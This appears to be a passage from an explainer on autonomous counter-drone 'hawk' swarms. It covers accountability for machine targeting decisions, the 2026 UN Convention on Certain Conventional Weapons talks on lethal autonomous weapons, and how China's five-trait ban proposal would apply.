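An intercepted drone has nobody on board, so a mistake may destroy only a machine. But a hawk drone could also misidentify a rescue helicopter as an attacker, or wreckage could fall on people below. Still, campaigners and officials distinguish sharply between destroying machines and hunting people. In a January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity.

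The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants the ban to cover weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The ban would not cover hawks that chase only drones, but it might cover the attacking pigeons, because a base usually has people in it. A swarm that chose its own way to strike an occupied building could kill people even if its program contained only coordinates.

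The hawks' rules are also easy to reuse. An engineer could apply a score based on distance and speed to anything that moves, including vehicles or people on the ground. Recognising those targets would be a separate problem, but the rule for dividing them among the drones could stay the same.

### Can anyone blame the black box?

Zhu Qichao, a strategist at China's National University of Defense Technology, has warned about people using AI's "black box" as an excuse. An April 2026 commentary in China Daily describes a hypothetical case in which a machine attacks a school bus, the commander blames the code, and the programmer blames the black box, while the machine itself can't be put on trial.

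Written rules make the programmer's excuse much weaker. Suppose a hawk scores targets by adding two distances, as in the toy round, and destroys a rescue helicopter. An investigator with the recorded positions can recalculate every score and find that the helicopter's was the lowest. Nothing in the formula distinguishes helicopters from drones, so the investigator can ask who left that distinction out and who approved the result.

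If the hawk used a neural network to recognise drones, though, the rule would be clear, but people might not be able to explain why the network had labelled the helicopter a drone. Simple rules can also interact in ways their authors didn't expect. For example, if one hawk switches between two pigeons with nearly equal scores, it can make the other hawks switch too.

A commander who switched on the hawk drones can still deny choosing the helicopter as a target, even if every line of the program is readable. Only a rule about who is responsible for the launch addresses that excuse.

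The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, advises the US Department of Defense to favour "accuracy and traceability over explainability" in autonomous weapons, because it considers advanced deep learning necessary for full autonomy. Traceability means being able to reconstruct which data and which version of the program led to a decision. Judging by the abstracts, the Beihang hawks' decisions could be both traced and explained, but the hawks might lose to a learned system whose decisions can only be traced.

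### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its decisions require consensus, so any party can block them.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a report that includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), this was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced major last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

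An earlier draft, in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention, even if a person has set the parameters for their targets. The experts later changed the wording. According to a United Nations transcript, their chair explained in September that they understood it to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

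The chair also distinguished between ordering a system to attack a particular enemy formation that personnel have identified and letting it choose targets within a category they set. A system that chooses within a category still fits the description, so an armed hawk swarm told to destroy any drone that approached a base would seem to count. The same swarm would probably still count if an officer sent it against five specific aircraft, because it would still be capable of choosing targets itself.

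Fitting the description doesn't make a weapon illegal. Governments still had to decide what rules to attach, and they put that off at their conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty (Stanciuc, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, 2026). Countries will "elaborate" an instrument, and the experts will report back in 2028. The result could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

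Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc writes that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement.

### What China's position would allow

China says it supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe". Gerald Mako examines what that means in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning only weapons that have five traits at once. A hawk swarm could easily avoid the ban:

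| Trait | Would a hawk swarm have it? |
|---|---|
| **Lethality** | Perhaps not, if it attacks only drones |
| **Full autonomy, with no way for a person to intervene** | Only if its operators couldn't contact it after launch |
| **No way to stop it** | Not if it had a working recall command |
| **Indiscriminate effects** | Depends on how well it recognises drones |
| **Uncontrolled evolution** | Not with fixed rules |

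A weapon that lacked any one of these traits would fall outside the ban. Hawks that followed fixed rules would therefore be exempt even if they were lethal, indiscriminate and impossible to recall. A neural network that stopped learning before the military deployed it would probably be exempt too.

China would regulate other autonomous weapons by requiring "appropriate" human involvement. Mako thinks this could allow systems that a person supervises without approving each attack. A hawk swarm with a stop button could qualify, even if the supervisor had very little time to press it.

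China (2025) also told the convention's members that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, China must review whether new weapons are lawful. Mako notes that Beijing discloses very little about these reviews, and that other major powers are similarly secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building. If the Chinese military did adopt the hawks, outsiders might never learn what its lawyers had concluded about them.
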